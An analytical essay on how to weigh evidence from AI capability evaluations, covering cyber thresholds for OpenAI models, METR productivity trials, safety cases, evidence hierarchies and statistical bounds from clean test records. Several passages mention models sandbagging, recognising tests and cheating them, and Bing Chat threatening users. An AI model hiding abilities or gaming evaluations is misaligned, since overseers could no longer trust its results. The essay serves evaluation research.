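OpenAI itself judged whether its models met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for the forthcoming Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) made the stronger claim that the model had reached critical hacking abilities, and reported that OpenAI was delaying its release. By 3 September OpenAI had dropped its qualification, and its *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra meets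 the threshold.

AISI says that its results support this verdict for both models. That seems right for the second route to the threshold, which is close to what the models did in Zero Energy. Results from a single simulated network are much weaker evidence for the first route, which requires success against many real systems. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) without waiting for better evidence. This is sensible for an agency that advises defenders, since most of the precautions are worth taking anyway.

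### Software: slower developers, higher scores

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) describes the best-known trial of AI help with ordinary work, run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers carried out 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when they could (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers had predicted savings of almost 40%.

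Benchmark results from those months looked much better for AI. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and a computer marks the answers by running tests on the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the developers used most, scored about 62%.

Benchmark scores, expert forecasts and users' own impressions therefore all agreed, and the trial contradicted them. These three sources were probably not independent, since the forecasters had presumably seen the benchmarks and the developers had heard the same optimistic talk as everybody else. The trial tested only experts working on code they had known for years, so the slowdown may not apply to beginners or to unfamiliar projects.

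To look for the source of the conflict, METR then had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 similar real tasks. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use as it stood, because of problems such as missing documentation and poor test coverage. A benchmark that only runs tests would have counted the passing code as a success, although a developer would have had to spend time fixing it.

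From August 2025 METR ran a larger trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had also risen, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 81% in November 2025.

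METR did not trust its new figures. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. For example, if ten tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the other seven, the average saving is 15%. If a developer withholds those three, METR is left with seven tasks on which AI saves no time. Randomisation can't correct this, because the developers chose which tasks to submit before METR randomly assigned them.

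METR had to judge this evidence without a set threshold. It thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but that its data were weak evidence of how much, so it decided to redesign the experiment. Someone following a rule that always preferred randomised trials would have missed this weakness, which METR learned about by talking to the participants. Newer AI tools have since replaced those used in both trials, so neither trial is a good guide to how much AI helps programmers at the end of 2026.

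### Thresholds and tiers

A developer's threshold is a written description of an ability that calls for extra protection. Deciding whether a model fits the description takes judgement, though once a company decides that it does, the consequences can follow more or less by rule. Two competent teams looking at the same Zero Energy results could disagree about whether a network without defenders is a "hardened target".

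OpenAI's wording in August is one way to act while such questions remain open. If a company must add protection whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, conflicting evidence leads to more caution rather than delay. The company still has to judge when it has ruled the ability out.

AISI said in 2024 that it wanted to define in advance which test results would count as crossing each threshold. People would then argue about the cut-off before they knew which models would meet it, as they can with IARC's table for carcinogens.

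AISI also described a rule for the order of testing, in which quick automated tests come first. If these produce worrying or surprising results, testers spend a week or two on more careful work, and may go on to full red-teaming and uplift trials. Somebody has to decide which results are worrying. The quick tests may also miss something, in which case nobody runs the slower tests that would have caught it. AISI called it an open question how well results at one tier predict results at the next.

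### Turning scores into levels

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* sets out a more mechanical procedure. Testers sort tasks by difficulty, choose a cut-off success rate in advance (such as 10%), and calculate the model's success rate at each difficulty level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate crosses the cut-off. Irregular accepts that this loses information, but says decision-makers often need a single number.

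Two teams with the same tasks and the same cut-off will get the same answer, but that answer depends heavily on the cut-off. Irregular later published these success rates for two models.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

With a cut-off of 10%, both models are rated "hard", although GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least twice as often on every level that either model could do. With a cut-off of 20%, GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't reach even the easy level, while GPT-6 Astra is still rated "hard". With a cut-off of 35%, GPT-6 Astra passes the easy level, fails the medium one and passes the hard one, so the rule gives no clear rating. The method works best when success falls steadily as tasks get harder, but GPT-6 Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. Either chance played a part or the labels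 don't match how difficult the tasks are for this model.

AISI uses a different conversion, called a time horizon, which estimates how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks that a model can complete with a chosen reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). The later estimate is for 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit. A test with AISI's limit would probably have recorded many of the model's successes on Zero Energy as failures.

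A capability level does not by itself show how much risk a model poses. Irregular leaves the assessment of risk to threat modelling, in which experts list the combinations of abilities that would make a particular attack possible. A model counts as a risk if it has every ability in any one combination. Checking a model against the list is mechanical, but experts may disagree about what belongs on the list, and they may leave out a combination that nobody has thought of.

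### Statistical models of test results

Simple averages can mislead when testers have many results on some tasks and few on others. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 easy tasks and 2 of 10 hard ones. Its success rate is 84% across all the tasks, but averaging the rates for the two groups gives 55%.

AISI's *HiBayES* describes a Bayesian model with several layers for data like these. The model groups repeated attempts by task and tasks by subject, with overall ability as the top layer. The software estimates all the layers together, so the estimate for a subject with few tasks has a wider range of uncertainty and draws partly on data from the other subjects. Such a model can also correctly treat twelve runs on one network as repeated attempts at a single task.

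The calculation follows fixed rules once an analyst has decided how to group the tasks and which assumptions to start from. It gives a better estimate of how well a model does on tasks like those in the test. But the analyst has to judge separately whether those tasks resemble the danger people are worried about.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a formula to connect evidence from trials with evidence from benchmarks. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how uplift rises with benchmark scores, then predict a new model's uplift from its scores alone. They would run new trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift was high. AISI hopes its own method might one day do something similar.

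A formula that predicted trial results from benchmark scores would be very useful, because benchmarks take days and trials take months. But there are too few trials to support one. With five benchmarks and six trials, a formula could match past results almost perfectly and still predict new ones badly. Uplift depends on the task as well as the model. In Anthropic's trial, Claude Opus 4 more than doubled people's scores for written plans. But when Hong and colleagues gave novices that model and several others, no more of them completed the core laboratory work than novices without the models. A formula fitted to written plans would have predicted the laboratory result badly.

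### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024 AISI published a template for one type, an "inability" argument that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. A simple version might have four steps:

1. Every serious attack that experts can identify requires at least one ability on a list.
2. A set of tests measures those abilities.
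3. The model fails the tests.
4. The testers tried hard enough that an attacker would not do much better.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would support the third step. The fourth step would need separate evidence, such as further failures with a larger budget and better tools. Testers have often underestimated models at this step. After December's results, nobody could make this argument for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI would have to argue instead that its safeguards prevent misuse, and refusal rates and monitoring would matter more than scores on hacking tests.

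The rules for a safety case mainly concern its form. Every claim must have support, and readers can see which step they reject. Reviewers must still judge how much support is enough at each step, and two competent reviewers could disagree. But the format suits conflicting evidence, because each finding has to go beside the claim it bears on. A company that cited the trial by Hong and colleagues to show that a late-2026 model is safe would have to write down a further claim, that newer models help novices no more than those of mid-2025 did. The trial provides no evidence for that claim, so a reviewer would ask for some.

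## Can a medical-style hierarchy be used to judge AI capability evaluations?

A safety case shows which claim each finding bears on, but readers still have to decide how much weight to give the finding. Several researchers have proposed ranking evidence with hierarchies modelled on those in medicine. Such a ranking can help if people specify the claim first, because a method that gives the best evidence that an AI model can do something may give poor evidence that it can't.

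### Tiers, ladders and guidelines

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that builds tests for AI models, has the simplest proposal. Its *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* sorts evidence that AI raises the risk of a biological attack into four tiers. From lowest to highest, they are theoretical arguments, evaluations on a computer, uplift studies in real laboratories, and actual incidents and near misses. Developing a benchmark for the second tier costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a large enough uplift study costs millions.

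SecureBio partly ranks evidence by how well it would persuade sceptical decision-makers, which isn't quite the same as ranking it by reliability. The evaluation tier is also very broad, ranging from multiple-choice biology exams to simulated research in which a model redesigns a pathogen's genome. SecureBio finds the genome task much more convincing than an exam, so an official can learn little about the strength of an evaluation from its tier alone.

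In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) rank evidence separately for internal and external validity. They focus mainly on bias, such as a hiring system that favours men, but they offer the two rankings as a step towards an equivalent of medicine's Oxford levels of evidence.

| Level | Internal validity | External validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard measures, such as accuracy on a dataset | Simulated or synthetic tests |
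| 2 | Checks throughout the design process | Benchmarks |
| 3 | Formal proofs and inspection of the system's structure | Tests in realistic settings, including trials with users |
| 4 | Combined evidence on performance, robustness, bias and uncertainty | Tests that link a system's inner workings to its behaviour |
| 5 | (none) | Continuous monitoring in real use |

Separate ladders show some trade-offs that a single list hides. A study that compares users of an AI system with a control group gets the top level for internal validity but only level 1 or 2 for external validity, because it is still an experiment. Long-term monitoring gets level 2 for internal validity and level 5 for external validity. But "user-centered trials" appear at external level 3, so two competent assessors could place the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues anywhere from level 1 to level 3 for external validity.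 Maghool and Ceravolo also give no rule for comparing a study that is strong on one ladder with one that is strong on the other.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) does not rank study types. Its 33 guidelines cover only randomised trials of help from AI, and rest on five principles: internal validity, external validity, sound statistics, openness, and construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. These principles have no fixed order, since strength on one can't make up for weakness on another. For example, a well-randomised trial gives "a credible answer to the wrong question" if its outcome is badly chosen.

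The guidelines include a standard sentence for reporting a result, with blanks for who took part, what task they did, what AI access they had, what the comparison was, how large the effect was and how long the study lasted. A claim that doesn't fit this sentence probably goes beyond the evidence. This is similar to GRADE's practice of making people fill in headings. There is also a similar gap in the evidence for it, because nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better trials.

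### One success and many failures

Case reports rank low in medicine because many patients get better without treatment, so one recovery is weak evidence for a drug. But a language model is very unlikely to break into a well-defended network by luck. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore treat a success as conclusive evidence that a model has at least that ability. The "all or none" rule in the Oxford levels of evidence makes a similar exception in medicine.

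Testers must still rule out other explanations for a success, such as the model having memorised the answers during training or found a way to cheat. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a likelihood ratio to measure how well a test does this. If capable models always pass a test and 5% of incapable models also pass, one success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/0.05, or 20.

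*M-CARE* (2026) follows medicine more closely. It is a format for reporting odd behaviour in AI models, much as doctors report unusual cases. It places uncontrolled observations at the lowest of four levels of evidence, where they can suggest hypotheses but not confirm them. This makes sense for a claim about why a model misbehaved. But a single working program is enough to show that a model can write one that breaks into a certain system.

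Failures are much harder to interpret. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. When another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

A drug trial can also fail because the dose was too low. But pharmacologists can measure how much of a drug reaches the blood, and nobody has an equivalent measure of how much of a model's ability testers have brought out. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a model's failures on tests cannot set an upper limit on what it can do. SecureBio is more hopeful, and argues that if a model still does badly after testers have properly elicited its abilities, people can be more confident that it doesn't pose the corresponding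 risk.

These positions differ less than they seem to when the worry is human misuse, because testers then need to get more out of a model than an attacker could, not everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle but doubt that testers manage it now. Testers can have advantages over attackers, such as a version without safeguards and permission to train it further, but they lose most of these once attackers can download or steal the model.

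### Results that go out of date

The steroid dexamethasone has not changed since 2020, but AI companies replace their models every few months. SecureBio expects that researchers might repeat a large uplift trial every year, but not for each new model. Under the trial guidelines, researchers should keep the model version fixed throughout a study. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the result then applies to a version that few people may still be using when the paper is published.

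A commenter on SecureBio's post noticed that the arrival of newer models affects positive and negative results differently. If one model gives dangerous help, its successor can probably do so too, and the remaining question is whether the safeguards hold. But a finding of no uplift from one model doesn't imply the same for its successor. People could turn this into a fairly firm rule by lowering the rating of a negative result when a more capable model appears and keeping the rating of a positive one.

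The comparison group also changes. Search engines now give AI-written answers, so participants who are supposed to have only the internet may get AI help anyway. A trial could then find little difference between the groups because both had AI help.

### Tests that a model can recognise

People in medical trials often behave differently because they know they are being studied, and researchers deal with this partly by concealing who gets the drug. The drug's chemistry is the same whether or not there is a trial, but an AI model may perform differently when a prompt looks like a test. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model might deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

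Repeating the test doesn't solve this problem, because every run can contain the same clue. Some researchers have proposed training a model further to bring out hidden abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work where people can supply examples of success, as with known software flaws. It would not work for an ability that no human has, since there would be no examples to train on.

### What a score measures

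The RECOVERY trial counted deaths, an outcome whose definition is undisputed. A benchmark score is a less direct measure of what people want to know. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that treating a score as a measure of ability presupposes a theory of what ability is. Most evaluators average correctness across all questions, which implies that every question is equally informative. Educational testers have other theories. In one, harder questions reveal more about some test-takers than others. In another, ability is a set of separate skills, and each question requires particular ones.

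Suppose that making a virus takes both planning and troubleshooting, and a benchmark has 80 questions on planning and 20 that also need troubleshooting. A model that plans perfectly but cannot troubleshoot scores 80%. An evaluator who averages the answers would call it highly capable, while one who thinks a user needs the model for both skills would say it fails at the task. If the likely user is a trained biologist who can troubleshoot without the model, the score is alarming. Adding more questions of the same kind would not show which reading is right.

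Jo and Wilson applied several such theories to the same benchmark results and got systematically different interpretations. They also point out that AI errors are not random in the way these theories assume. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, and most benchmarks contain only one wording of each question, so the score partly reflects the wording chosen.

A GRADE team could treat all this as indirectness, as it does when a trial measures bone density as a surrogate for fractures. That category fits AI evaluations well enough, but GRADE's advice on surrogates draws on decades of trials that measured both the surrogate and the real outcome, and there are hardly any such studies for AI.

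### The cost of missing a danger

Medical hierarchies mainly protect people from believing in treatments that don't work. A drug company has to show that its product has a benefit, and if the evidence is weak, the product isn't approved. When an AI model is tested for a dangerous ability, wrongly concluding that the ability is absent is the worse mistake. SecureBio calls this a "catastrophic asymmetry".

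Kaur turns the asymmetry into a rule. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a company should release it only when the odds of danger are below 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. If the odds start out even, the tests would have to lower them by a factor of 100. The rule is exact once someone has chosen the ratio of 100 and the starting odds.

The trial guidelines are instead strict about false positives, which could set bad precedents in a young field. Under the guidelines, researchers who claim a new effect of AI should have a p-value below 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold has only about a 50% chance at the stricter one. That lower chance is acceptable for claims that AI makes workers more productive. But if a company released a model whenever a trial found no significant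 uplift, the stricter threshold would increase the number of dangerous models released.

The guidelines reduce this danger by recommending effect sizes with confidence intervals, and labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" instead of a pass or fail. In medicine, researchers who want to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one also state beforehand how large a difference they must exclude. Researchers running a trial meant to clear an AI model should likewise state beforehand how much uplift they must exclude.

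### A different order for each claim

An official might want to know whether a model can do something at all, whether it helps people on average, or whether it lacks an ability. For each of these claims, the table ranks five methods by how strongly a result in the claim's favour would support it, with 1 the strongest. The rankings assume competent work.

| Method | "It can" | "It helps people on average" | "It cannot" |
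|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled testing on a realistic task | 1: one repeatable success is enough | 3: the testers are not typical users | 1: if the same procedure succeeds on a model known to have the ability |
| Incident in real use | 2: realistic, but the AI's part may be unclear | 4: failed attempts rarely come to light | 5: perhaps nobody has tried |
| Uplift trial | 3: participants did some of the work | 1: measures the average directly | 3: other users might succeed |
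| Benchmark | 4: may show only that it can answer the questions | 2: if past trials show that scores track help | 2: if the model fails at a necessary step |
| Theoretical argument | 5: many plausible abilities turn out to be absent | 5: too many unknowns about users | 4: strong only if something essential is missing |

Uplift trials come first only in the middle column, and incidents fall from second place to last as the claim changes. People could dispute neighbouring ranks. Someone who distrusts benchmarks, for example, could put uplift trials above them in the last column. But a single order for all three columns would be hard to defend, as it was for the different claims officials make about policies.

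SecureBio's order, from incidents down to theory, matches the first column except for skilled testing, which SecureBio counts among evaluations and so ranks below uplift studies. SecureBio has no separate tier for demonstrations. It treats them mainly as a way to present other evidence, though it concedes that they can prove an ability exists. Its order fits the last column worst, because that column puts incidents last and ranks benchmarks above uplift trials. The tiers also don't distinguish a success from a failure on the same test, although that difference often matters more than the choice of test.

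A panel could use the table to set a starting rating, as GRADE does with its starting levels, and then lower the rating for stated reasons. For example, it would be easy to check whether a newer model has been released, but deciding whether the task resembles the danger would take more judgement.

*AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating AI agents, also scores how good something is separately from how strong the evidence for it is, and this feature is worth copying. A strong safeguard that a company has only described gets a high rating with a low level of evidence. A single combined score would hide the difference between that safeguard and a mediocre one that outsiders had tested thoroughly.

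### How much a clean record can show

The case for "it cannot" often rests on a long series of tests in which nothing went wrong. The strength of such a record is one of the few things here that people can calculate. If a model produces a harmful output in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a simple approximation:

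highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence ≈ 3 / n

If testers see no harmful outputs in 1,000 runs, they can exclude rates above about 0.3%. To exclude a rate of one in a million, they would need about 3 million runs without a harmful output. These would cost roughly $500 million at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. At a rate of one in a million, a model that answers a billion requests would still produce about 1,000 harmful outputs.

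This "rule of three" dates from 1983, and medical researchers use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. Kaur builds on it to define an evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between danger and safety on a given testing budget. The next table uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a well-known safety benchmark. The last column shows how many clean prompts would shift the odds tenfold towards a rate half as high.

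| Rate of harmful outputs | Chance that 520 prompts produce none | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 460,514 |

Existing benchmarks are therefore large enough to give good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. If nobody can do more than 100,000 independent runs, a record with no failures less than doubles the odds of safety once the failure rates in question fall below about 1.4 in 100,000. For rates that low, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

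Kaur also reports that, when failures are common, a clean record is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is true but easy to misread, because the single failure can also be evidence of safety. With 520 prompts, a failure rate of 1% would produce about five harmful outputs, and a rate of 0.5% would produce two or three. Seeing only one therefore favours the lower rate, though less strongly than seeing none would. If the question is whether the model can produce a harmful output at all, one failure shows that it can.

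A skilled attempt to make a model misbehave can provide as much evidence as thousands of benchmark prompts. Suppose a team of experts succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, which cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If unsafe models misbehave on 1 in 1,000 benchmark prompts and acceptable ones on half as many, it would take about 4,400 prompts without misbehaviour to cut the odds as much. But if the team succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, its failure would cut the odds only by a factor of 1.5.

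A team needs a positive control, a model known to have the ability being tested, to learn how often its method succeeds against unsafe models. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability in them. Publishing that figure would take little effort, and without it readers cannot tell whether an attack failed because the model lacks the ability or because the team did poor work.

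Kaur presents the limit of what a benchmark can show as calculable "rather than merely a matter of judgment". Two teams that see no failures in the same number of runs will indeed calculate the same upper bound on the failure rate. But the calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%.

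The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the requests. This doesn't show how closely the benchmark prompts resemble those of real attackers, and there is no large public collection of attackers' prompts to compare them with. Somebody has to judge that similarity, because more clean runs can't establish it.

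### Calibrating cheap tests against a few trials

SecureBio's most useful idea is to connect the tiers. A few good trials might show which benchmarks track how much an AI helps people in practice. Researchers would record what participants asked the AI and where they went wrong. If the model failed to warn people about a common laboratory mistake, researchers could check whether a benchmark question about that step exposes the same weakness, and whether newer models answer it correctly. SecureBio calls benchmarks that pass such checks "correlates of uplift", after the measurements of immunity that vaccine researchers use to estimate protection.

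Medicine has long used surrogate outcomes of this kind, often with discouraging results. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* notes that many drugs given accelerated approval in the United States based on surrogates did not receive full approval after trials that measured real clinical outcomes.

 The same 2026 paper also warns that a measurement can predict patients' outcomes well and still be a poor surrogate.

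This happened with heart drugs in the 1980s. Patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A large trial then found that more patients died on two of these drugs than on placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the beats.

Statisticians therefore check across many trials whether treatments that change the surrogate more also change the real outcome more. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies this trial-level test to evaluations of language models. For biological uplift, researchers would need trials of many different models to check whether the models with higher benchmark scores also helped people more.

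The shortage of trials is again a problem. If six trials showed a correlation of 0.8 between benchmark scores and uplift, the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 0.98; with thirty trials, it would run from 0.62 to 0.90. The existing studies also measured such different things that nobody can fit one line through their results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one study in which AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks, and a laboratory study of eight people that found no evidence of uplift.

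A surrogate may also work for some people and not for others. *SurroPilot* (2026) cites cancer research in which the link between a surrogate and the real outcome varied substantially across molecular subtypes of the disease. Similarly, a benchmark that tracks how much AI helps novices may not track how much it helps trained biologists. SecureBio thinks that the first people to misuse AI in this way will probably be nearly capable already, so calibrating a benchmark only on novices could miss the most important group.

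Detailed records of how participants used the AI are more promising than a correlation. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends studying how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing only whether uplift occurred. If several participants failed because the AI gave them the wrong temperature, and a newer model gives the right one, researchers have a specific reason to expect more successes. They wouldn't have that reason if the participants had failed for lack of manual skill.

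Companies' incentives are also a problem. SecureBio warns that a company could suppress a model's score on a dangerous test while the underlying ability kept growing, and a calibration based on earlier models would then mislead its users. Calibrated benchmarks seem useful for choosing which new models need a trial, but much less safe as a reason to skip one. Regulators who approve a drug on a surrogate usually require a later trial to confirm the benefit. A company could likewise treat a low score as provisional until the next scheduled uplift trial.

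### Should governments wait for better evidence?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments should not demand strong evidence of harm before they introduce any AI regulation. They think the available evidence underrepresents harms that are hard to measure, have no precedent or embarrass the companies that know about them. For instance, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023.

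They also recall that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it. Nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28% at 95% confidence, which supports their point.

Casper and colleagues argue that, historically, industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to think that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". These precedents are a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting. They are weaker evidence that waiting is usually wrong, because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger was real. To judge how often caution is justified, we would also need to count warnings about dangers that turned out not to be real.

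Casper and colleagues' best argument depends on the difference between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what manufacturers can put in food. Process rules govern how developers do their work, as nutrition labelling rules do for food manufacturers. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Their 15 suggestions include registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

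One of their targets is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who wanted evidence of risks to meet a high standard before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues call the article's goals too vague to use, and object that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to industry. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't show that the argument is wrong. The two sides also disagree less than the tone suggests, because a highly committal policy is much the same as a strict substantive rule. Supporters of evidence-based AI policy have since called for testing before release and protection for outside researchers, both of which would also produce evidence.

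In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues for rigour. Health officials can use GRADE to decide which evidence is credible enough for policy, but AI has no process as mature. European law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to use state-of-the-art evaluations, but experts have not agreed which evaluations those are. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to organise that agreement in the way the United Nations' climate panel does, where authors argue until they agree and describe remaining uncertainty in standard terms.

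Agreement on which tests are valid would help a great deal, because without it each company can choose tests that suit it. But Bommasani concedes that the climate panel's method may play down extreme possibilities, because experts agree most easily about expected outcomes. AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks, so a government that waited for consensus before acting would wait longest on the risks with the worst consequences.

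The amount of evidence the government needs should depend on the action it is considering. Suppose that ignoring a real danger would do 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary filter on questions about pathogens, but only twice as much as an unnecessary ban on a model. Suppose also that either measure would prevent the harm from that danger. By Kaur's rule, the filter is justified once the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1%, whereas the ban needs a probability above one third. Medicine already allows for this, as the World Health Organization's decision on antibodies against omicron showed.
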